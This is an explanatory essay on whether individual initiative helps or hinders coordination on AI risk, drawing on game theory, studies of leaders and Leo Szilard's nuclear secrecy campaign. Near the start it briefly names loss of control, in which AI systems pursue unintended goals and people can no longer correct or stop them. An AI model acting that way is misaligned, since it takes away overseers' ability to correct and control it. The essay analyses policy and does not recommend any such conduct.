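# Whether individual human agency helps or hinders coordination on risks from advanced AI

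## What do individual agency and coordination mean here?

Individual agency is a person's readiness and ability to act on their own judgement and change outcomes. Coordination means that several parties reach and keep to a joint course of action that each would find hard or costly to follow alone. The two meet in the politics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a small number of companies build the most capable systems and a fairly small number of people shape what those companies do. Some of these people founded the companies on their own initiative. Others have resigned from them in protest, drafted laws to restrain them or organised campaigns to stop them. It is a matter of dispute whether people like this make it easier or harder for companies, governments and publics to act together on the risks, which are mainly these:

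- Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.
- Concentration of power: a few people or companies control AI so capable that they no longer need anyone else's consent.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks from advanced AI by whether the main responsibility lies with the people who use a system, the system itself, or a wider process that no single actor intended. They put concentration of power in the third group. They treat coordination failures as making all the other risks worse, since such failures can block a common response even when everyone agrees on the problem.

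In early December 2026, a handful of companies are close together at the frontier, the highest current level of AI capability. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The leaders of these companies have publicly asked for a slower pace. Amodei did so in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, and Altman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The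 companies are still building, however. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' hostile blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, and Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* noted recent releases from OpenAI and Google. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats take over Congress in January with several AI bills in circulation but no consensus on their core, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The same article cited a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

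### Readiness, power and authority

People use "agency" to mean at least three things: the readiness to act without being asked, the power to have an effect, and the authority to decide or refuse. These often go together, but a person can have any one without the other two.

Jacob Coxon was ready to act without being asked. In September 2026 he resigned as a researcher at Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between his employer and OpenAI, and he wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He had no right to decide whether either company trained its next model, and both carried on. Business Standard counted his resignation among the triggers of that month's debate, so he seems to have had some power over what people discussed, but very little over what the companies built.

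A hypothetical systems administrator at a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) illustrates power on its own. Her credentials would let her copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and post them online. Company rules forbid this and she has never considered it, but she could still, in an afternoon, change who has access to advanced AI. AI may put more people in a similar position if Grey and Segerie are right that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what used to take teams of experts.

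Authority can mean just as little in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would set up a new regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under such a law, the official in charge would have little more than a legal right to refuse if he had no engineers who could test a model, courts suspended every order he issued, and he preferred not to issue any.

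The distinction matters because "people should have more agency" is a different proposal in each sense. More readiness would mean more people who speak up or start things. More power might mean wider access to capable AI, and more authority might mean a vote, a veto or a protected right to refuse an order. People who worry about reckless individuals are usually worried about readiness and power without authority, while those who worry about passive institutions are worried about officials who have plenty of authority but aren't ready to use it. The chief executive of a frontier developer has a good deal of all three, which is partly why so much of the argument is about a few named people.

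Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, also reject a single scale of agency in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They describe each agent by a profile of capacities, including having goals, planning, learning from feedback, and autonomy, by which they mean exercising the other capacities more or less without outside control. Their basic list covers what an agent can do, so it reasonably leaves out authority, which a person has only if other people recognise it.

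The psychologist Albert Bandura drew a different distinction, based on how people exert influence. In individual agency, people act on what they can control themselves, as when a researcher declines a project. In proxy agency, they influence others who have the resources, knowledge or means to act for them, as when a voter presses a senator to support an audit law. In collective agency, they pool their knowledge, skills and resources and act together, as when a group of employees agree to refuse a project. Real campaigns mix these kinds. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that AP described, has just launched a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its supporters are acting collectively to persuade Congress to act for them, which is also proxy agency.

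Bandura also wrote in *Social cognitive theory* that collective agency operates through shared beliefs of efficacy, so what a group can do depends partly on what people expect of it. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, he rejected any duality between human agency and social structure, because people create social systems and those systems in turn organise people's lives. If that is right, individual agency and coordination are not opposites by definition. Someone has to propose a treaty or an audit scheme before anyone can join it. But a particular initiative may not help, and plenty could make agreement harder.

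"High agency" is the Silicon Valley term for people who treat obstacles and missing permission as problems to get around. People who use it as praise most admire readiness to act and tend to see a lack of authority as another obstacle, which is roughly where critics disagree with them.

### Two developers who can pause or race

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are made up, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

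| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this first table, nobody gains by cheating. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing too and only 3 by racing. The reason to race is fear of being the only one to pause, which yields 0.

A must be at least two-thirds confident that B will pause for pausing to be at least as good as racing. If A puts the probability that B will pause at *p*, pausing brings A an average of 4*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If A thinks B is equally likely to race or pause, racing averages 2.5 and pausing 2. If A is 90% confident that B will pause, pausing averages 3.6 and racing 2.9.

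Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pause and one where both race, because in either case neither would gain by switching alone. Both would rather pause together, but that doesn't guarantee that they will. Developer A may race even if it knows that B would like to pause, because A suspects that B doesn't trust it to pause and will race as a result.

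Trust also gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose pausing is worth 4 only if every rival pauses, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pause is about 0.73, just high enough to make pausing the better choice. With four, it is about 0.66, which is just under the threshold, so racing becomes the better choice even though each rival looks quite reliable.

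In the second table, a developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a clear lead brings in customers and investment that a shared pause would not.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now brings A an average of 2 + 3*p*, and pausing brings 4*p*. Racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot be greater than 1. A therefore does better by racing even if it is certain that B will pause. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party's own incentives lead the group to a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached.

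Trust is not enough here, so somebody has to change the incentives. Suppose a law imposes a penalty *f* on any developer that races. Racing then brings 2 + 3*p* − *f*, and pausing is at least as good when *p* ≥ 2 − *f*. If the penalty is below 1, racing is still better whatever the other side does. A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the second table into a problem of trust like the first (at 4/3 the threshold is again 2/3). From 2 upwards, pausing is at least as good whatever the other side does. A penalty below 2 can therefore be enough if the developers already have some confidence in each other.

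What one person can do to help depends on which payoff table describes their situation. In the first, an executive who pauses where the rival can see it, or an inspector whom both sides believe, may raise *p* past the threshold and change the outcome. In the second, an executive who pauses first gives the rival the payoff of 5. Helping there requires the power to change the payoffs, which a legislator may have but most people can exercise only through others.

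Outsiders can't easily tell which table describes the AI race, in which each developer fears losing the lead if it is cautious. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out their view in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The uncertainty about other labs sounds like the first table. The disadvantage from pausing fits either table, because pausing alone hurts a developer in both. The tables differ only in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and executives have little reason to admit in public that they would carry on.

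The tables also don't explain why a developer would fight a rule that binds everyone, since each side prefers 4, 4 to 2, 2 in both. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders may have thought those particular proposals were bad, or they may value racing more than either side does in these tables.

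Much of the public argument about slowing down can be read as a disagreement about the entries in the tables. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told reporters that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. This puts *p* close to zero and makes pausing alone the worst outcome by far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes, which suggests that the payoff when both sides race should be much lower than 2. Suppose it is 0, because a race ends in disaster for everyone. In the first table, the expected payoff is then 4*p* for pausing and 3*p* for racing, so pausing is better if there is any chance that the other side will pause. In the second, racing is still better, with 5*p* against 4*p*, unless the people in charge come to believe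 that racing alone would be a disaster too.

Each developer in the tables is a single player with fixed preferences, but a real company is a group of people who disagree. Of the tables' simplifications, this one matters most for individual agency. Chai and Railton point out that an organised group can itself be an agent while also consisting of agents. A researcher can change what their company knows or is willing to do, and a founder can add a new player to the game. Anthropic's founders did so on the theory, which Amodei still defends, that a careful developer at the frontier could reduce the risk from the whole industry.

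## Do individuals change how dangerous technology develops?

On the structural view of history, incentives and the state of knowledge determine what people build, and individuals are more or less replaceable. A founder who starts an AI company usually changes little, because someone else was about to start a similar one, and a researcher who resigns usually changes little, because the company soon hires an equally good replacement. If that is true of AI, individual agency neither helps nor hinders coordination. Anyone who wants a safer outcome should then work only on incentives, though it's hard to see how that work could succeed if nobody's efforts make a difference.

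### Simultaneous invention

Much of the case that individuals are replaceable rests on how often people invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time, and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is. In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), they noted that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asked whether this wasn't bound to happen once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963),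 thought discoveries became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators had also turned their attention to the problem.

A list like this proves that simultaneous invention happens, but not that it is common, since nobody was collecting the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished and so puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers register their protein models before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Most discoveries therefore seem to have nobody else about to make them. If a scientist drops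 a project and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else completes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54–67%.

Important discoveries would probably be made without any particular individual, because people can often see in advance that they will be important, and many then work on them. For example, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Clancy uses a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery as an illustration, which gives a 12% chance that 20 years pass without one. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust but the branches are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody recognises until later.

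An individual who can't change whether a technology arrives may still change when it arrives, who controls it first and what rules apply to it. Simultaneous invention is good evidence about whether a technology will arrive, but much weaker evidence about these other outcomes. If the probability that someone else makes a discovery is the same each year, the average wait is one divided by that probability, which is ten years at 10% and two years at 50%. The telephone would have existed without Bell, but his lead of a few hours resulted in a legal dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in 1879 with his company in control of the invention.

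### National leaders who died in office

Economists have a cleaner test of whether individuals matter, though for heads of government rather than inventors. Comparing a country's growth under different leaders wouldn't reveal much about their influence, because growth also affects who stays in power. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes unusually afterwards and stays changed, the new leader is a likely cause. They left out assassinations, which a country's troubles may provoke. Of the 105 leaders in their data who died in office between 1945 and 2000, 77 died naturally or by accident, and they had usable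 growth data for 57 of those deaths.

In their model, a country's growth in a given year is *g* = *ν* + *θl* + *ε*, where *ν* is the country's usual growth rate, *l* is the quality of its leader, *θ* is how strongly that quality affects growth, and *ε* is chance. When a leader of quality *l′* replaces one of quality *l*, expected growth changes by *θ*(*l′* − *l*). The structural view could therefore be right either because the office gives its holder little leverage, so that *θ* is close to zero, or because any likely successor would be about as good, so that *l′* is close to *l*.

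Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death itself. The variance of these changes was 31% higher than it would normally be. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, a large effect. The probability of seeing such a result by chance was about 6% in one of their tests and about 2% in the other, so the evidence for the whole sample is moderately strong. When they dated the deaths five or six years too early, the effect disappeared, as expected. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, with an average change of almost exactly zero. In Mozambique it averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel and 2.4% after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

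The effect came from autocracies. Growth changed unusually after the deaths of 29 autocrats, implying an effect of about 2.1 points, but Jones and Olken found no detectable change after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, the effect was especially strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for the 15 who ruled with them. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter where institutions are weak. A legislature or a rival party can stop a leader from doing anything very unusual, whether good or bad, and they pointed out that democracy might have prevented both Machel's policies and Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China. I put less weight on the democratic result than on the autocratic one.

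 The democratic sample is small, and with two other ways of classifying democracies, one of Jones and Olken's tests did pick up some effects.

A founder who holds most of a company's votes, and whom the board can't dismiss, is more like an autocrat without a legislature than a prime minister. By analogy, it should matter more who runs such a company than who runs one with an independent board. But a country's growth is very different from a company's caution, and companies face a kind of competition that countries don't. No rival supplied the growth Mozambique lost when its economy shrank, but rivals can take customers and staff from an AI developer that slows down. A founder might therefore transform a company and barely affect the industry. Competition may also make successors alike. If investors will only fund people willing to race, *l′* − *l* is small however much power the founder has.

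The study also doesn't help anyone pick a good leader. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth and found that few of the contributions were statistically significant. This is a difficulty for any plan to make AI safe by putting the right person in charge, since even decades of economic data rarely show who the right person was.

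### Szilard's secrecy pact

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to restrain the development of nuclear weapons, then to speed it up, and then to restrain it again. He was a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for England in 1933, and he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. He patented it in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the idea unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

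The missing mechanism was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. News of its discovery in Germany reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. This discovery fits Merton's account well. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who later wrote that the Americans would have found fission within weeks if the Germans hadn't published it. In early 1939, nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer to themselves.

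His colleague Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might cable later if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

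The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication because he thought the majority should decide. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons each fission releases was crucial and still unpublished. He and the physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

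The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also feared that others would publish first, leaving them struggling to raise money for nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. This resembles the trust problem in the stag hunt. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard was ready to act, but he lacked the standing to convince the French that others would cooperate.

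The French and Fermi also believed that scientists everywhere were working on the neutron question, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment when the French did their first. Two laboratories could perhaps have kept the answer quiet for a while. Instead, Joliot published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises, this publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

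Without Szilard, physicists would probably have published everything in the spring of 1939, and they nearly did anyway. His longer-term effect was larger. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the secrecy campaign was Szilard's most important role. The campaign failed at first, but it got physicists used to screening papers for security, a system that gradually developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Weart's list of results that physicists withheld in 1940 includes the finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and the idea that reactors could make plutonium.

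According to MIRI, Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Governments at war would presumably have imposed secrecy eventually without him. He seems to have changed when the secrecy began and had scientists run it first.

### The Einstein letter

By the summer of 1939, Szilard wanted the United States to move faster. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt warning about German research and urging an American effort, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

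Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and he responded to the letter by setting up a modest committee that paid for experiments. By early 1941, the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. A British committee thought they would be much easier to build and sent a report saying so, but the American chairman did not pass it on. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out what had happened and helped to convince Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the US government's wartime research. Bush took control of the uranium work and sped it up, and by late 1942 it had become a programme to produce bombs.

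Wellerstein thinks that if Szilard had never arranged the letter, a similar committee would have formed elsewhere in the government and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time, though he admits this is speculative. He told Grace that serious historians of science wouldn't find his account very controversial, though his interpretations are stronger than most. MIRI also reported that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration, but Grace interviewed Wellerstein for that study, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, a counterfactual history, gives the letter more weight, treating it as the start of a slow sequence of events that ended with the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

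Even if Wellerstein is right, his account gives the structural view little support, because it moves the credit from Szilard to other individuals. He described Bush as probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started, since only Bush had both the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a bomb programme. Wellerstein also thinks that without the push from Britain, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. The war ended that August, so a delay of even a few months could have meant that nobody used a nuclear weapon before it ended. Bush and Oliphant may well have affected whether anyone dropped one on a city in 1945, though nuclear weapons would probably have existed eventually without them.

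### The petition of July 1945

As the war was ending, Szilard went back to arguing for restraint. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where he worked, had solved most of their main problems and had time to discuss what would come next. He and the physicist James Franck were prominent among those who warned that the United States couldn't keep the ideas behind the bomb secret and that other countries could build their own. In March 1945, a month before Roosevelt died, Einstein wrote to him again on Szilard's behalf. In a lecture excerpted in *Counterfactual Bomb*, the historian Lisa Jardine described Szilard's worry that the scientists had too little contact with the Cabinet members who made policy.

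In July, Szilard organised a petition among Manhattan Project scientists against using atomic bombs on Japan, at least until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as quoted in CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019). The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

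Of Szilard's three efforts, this one most clearly made no difference to the outcome, since the bombing went ahead despite his petition. Bohr and Bush also worried about an arms race during the war, and Bush lobbied the Secretary of War for a system of international control under which the United States would give up its bombs. Bush had the access that Szilard lacked, but he failed too. Wellerstein told Grace that international control was a common idea in the early post-war period, even among military men, until relations with the Soviet Union soured. Szilard had the most success with publication, where the physicists he was trying to persuade could act without anyone's permission.

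### What a year or two could change in AI

If one researcher doesn't make a given advance in AI capability, another probably will, because the value of such advances is obvious and several closely matched developers are pursuing them. Losing one researcher, or perhaps even one company, would probably delay the frontier by months rather than decades. Safety work may depend more on individuals where fewer people do it and its importance is harder to see in advance. For example, if only a handful of people are trying to work out how one developer could verify that another has stopped training, and the most promising of them gives up, it could be years before anyone else gets as far.

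How much a one-year delay matters depends on what else is under way. Suppose developers will build a dangerous system in three years, and governments need four to negotiate and staff an inspection scheme. Someone who delays the system by a year, or speeds up the negotiations by a year, makes it possible for inspectors to be in place when it arrives. If the scheme would take ten years, the same delay achieves much less. A talented engineer who brings the system forward by a year could also undo that delay.

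Early rules can also last much longer than the lead of whoever develops a technology first. The physicists who began censoring themselves in 1940 thought the secrecy would be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end shortly after the war, Wellerstein told Grace. Much of it became permanent. Someone who drafts the first workable audit rules for AI could therefore have influence for decades, even if they never change when any system arrives.

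## When does one person's action decide the outcome for all?

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Safety from an AI disaster is a public good, because nobody can protect the careful developers without also protecting the careless ones. How much one person can contribute to a public good depends on how people's efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that these efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities, in which the result depends only on the smallest effort or only on the largest.

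Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) asks what leads countries to supply global public goods. One country with a suitable spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Polio can spread again from a single country that fails to vaccinate. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, so each country's cut helps a little.

In the formulas below, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* people, companies or countries, and *X* is the amount of the good that everyone gets.

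| What sets the result | Formula | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | One team publishes a safety method that everyone can use |
| The weakest effort | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | One developer ignores a limit that the others keep |
| The sum of all efforts | *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Members of the public press for a law |

Suppose five developers put 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 units of effort into safety. The best effort is 9, the weakest is 2 and the sum is 21. If a developer at 3 goes up to 5, the sum rises to 23, but the best and weakest efforts stay the same. If the developer at 2 gives up instead, the weakest effort falls to 0 and the sum falls to 19, but the best effort is still 9.

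Whose action decides the outcome can change from one stage of the same work to the next. Only one team has to discover a way of checking whether a model is hiding its goals. But if the check is expensive to run, and one unchecked model could cause a disaster, safety depends on the developer least willing to pay for it. A brilliant researcher can discover the check without getting that developer to use it.

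### When one good effort is enough

If only the best effort counts, a person who takes the initiative can help everyone without anyone else's agreement. Suppose each team working on a safety method has an independent 20% chance of finding it. With five teams, the chance that at least one finds it is 67%, and a sixth team raises it to 74%. A twentieth team adds only about 0.3 percentage points, so initiative helps most where few people are trying.

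People have a good reason to leave this kind of work to others, because a team wastes its time if another team is going to find the method anyway. Hirshleifer showed that, in theory, people undersupply a public good even more when the best effort sets the result than when efforts add up. The theory also predicts that free riding, or relying on other people's contributions, is lowest when the weakest effort sets the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people take turns contributing in games with all three rules, and the results strongly supported these predictions.

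In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed a case in which each person either acts or doesn't, and one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. Suppose ten employees of an AI developer each notice that an important safety test is faulty. If anyone reports it, the company will fix the test, which is worth *b* to each employee. Whoever reports it loses *c*, perhaps through a delayed project and an annoyed manager, and *c* is less than *b*. If nobody reports it, they all get nothing.

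Each employee would rather report the fault than have nobody report it, but would most like a colleague to do it. Each employee's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. If the employees can't agree on who should act, and all reason in the same way, then in the stable outcome each acts with some probability.

Let *q* be the probability that any one of *N* employees stays silent. An employee who reports the fault gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who stays silent gets *b* unless all *N* − 1 colleagues stay silent too, so silence is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)) on average. For employees to be willing to do either, the two must be equal:

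*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)), so *q*^(N−1) = *c*/*b*, and *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all *N* stay silent is *q*^N, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1)). The results below assume that the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people makes each of them so much less likely to act that the group becomes less reliable. As *N* grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches *c*/*b*, or 10% here. Diekmann connected this kind of failure with "diffusion of responsibility", in which people feel less obliged to act because somebody else could. Each employee's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as they would get by deciding to report the fault themselves, so they gain nothing on average from having nine colleagues who could also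 report it.

The danger here is too little individual agency, specifically too little readiness to act, since every employee has the power to report the fault. If one person would always report it, the chance that nobody does falls to zero. Making reporting less burdensome also helps. If *c* falls to a hundredth of *b*, the chance that none of the ten acts falls from 7.7% to 0.6%. The company can also assign the job to someone in advance. Without such an arrangement, at the original *c*, an average of 2.3 of the ten report the fault when one would be enough, and sometimes nobody does. All of this assumes that reporting is good for everyone and that they know it. Where people may misjudge this, a bigger group also has more people who might act by mistake.

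The model probably underestimates large groups. In experiments, people in larger groups have tended to volunteer more often than it predicts, and *Let George Do It*, which describes Diekmann's game, also notes that many large groups have overcome free riding in practice. This may be partly because people often share the burden of volunteering. For example, a manager can more easily punish one employee who complains than 50 who sign the same letter. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) modifies the game so that each additional volunteer sharply reduces this burden. If the burden is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to get the job done.

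### When one defector is enough

Suppose that several developers agree not to train models above a certain size until outside inspectors approve, and that a single unapproved model could cause a disaster. If each of *n* developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping to the limit, the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five developers and 36% for 20. For 20 developers to have a 90% chance of all keeping to the limit, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

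It matters a lot which developer a person can influence. Making one of the five developers completely reliable raises the chance that all keep to the limit from 0.77 to 0.81. But if one of the five is less careful than the rest and has only an even chance of keeping to the limit, the chance that all do is 0.41, and bringing that developer up to the standard of the others raises it to 0.77. Unfortunately, people who worry about AI risk may be more likely to work for developers that are already careful.

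The result also depends on the assumption that developers act independently. Developers that rely on the same inspectors might all keep to the limit while they trust those inspectors, and all abandon it if they lose that trust. The chance that they all keep to it could then be as high as 0.95, even with 20 developers.

How closely AI safety follows the weakest-effort rule depends on the risk. Misuse may follow it fairly closely, because a criminal can look for whichever model has the worst safeguards. For loss of control, the answer depends on whether careful developers could contain a dangerous system that someone else built. If they could, one careless developer would be a serious problem but wouldn't decide the outcome for everyone.

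Hirshleifer was quite optimistic about weakest-link goods. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, retell his story of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on their own land and the whole island floods if the weakest dike breaks. Neighbours' strong dikes can't make up for a citizen's own weak one, so anyone who expects the others to build good dikes has good reason to build one too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

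The analogy with AI works only if a developer has nothing to gain from being the weakest link. A citizen of Anarchia who skimps on a dike gets flooded, but a developer that ignores a training limit may win customers before anything goes wrong, if anything does. Anarchia resembles the stag hunt, whereas developers that gain by ignoring the limit are in a prisoner's dilemma, where one defector still ruins the result. Barrett covers weakest links and "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do, in separate chapters. Grey and Segerie similarly list corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit, separately from coordination failures.

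### Experiments with weakest links

Even without any temptation to cheat, groups often fail. In a game from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, without knowing what the others will pick. A player who picks *k*, in a group whose lowest choice is *m*, receives

0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*.

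A high number, like a strong dike, costs more and pays off only if everyone else picks a high number too. Each player gets 1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 0.70 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 gets only 0.10.

Suppose for simplicity that each of the others will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 is then better than picking 1 if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others pick 7. With one other player, you need to be more than 50% confident that they will pick 7. If the others choose independently, you need to be about 79% confident in each of them when there are three, and about 95% when there are 14.

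Cartwright and colleagues summarised experiments on games like this. Pairs did well and groups of three did fairly well, but in larger groups contributions typically fell quickly to the minimum. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, thought uncertainty about what other players would do drove the results. This counts against the view that developers will restrain themselves once they all agree that restraint is best.

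Cartwright and colleagues tested whether one person could lead a group out of this trap. They had 108 people at the University of Kent play the game in fixed groups for ten rounds at a time. In some groups of four, one player chose first and the other three saw that choice before making their own. This leader was either randomly selected or whoever chose fastest. After each round, the players learned the group's lowest number but not who had picked it.

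| Group | Average payoff, all rounds | Average payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Four players, voluntary leader | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Leaders helped, but even by the last round, groups with leaders earned far less than the possible 1.30. They did no better than leaderless groups of three, so having a leader helped about as much as having one player fewer. Volunteer leaders appeared to do slightly better than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

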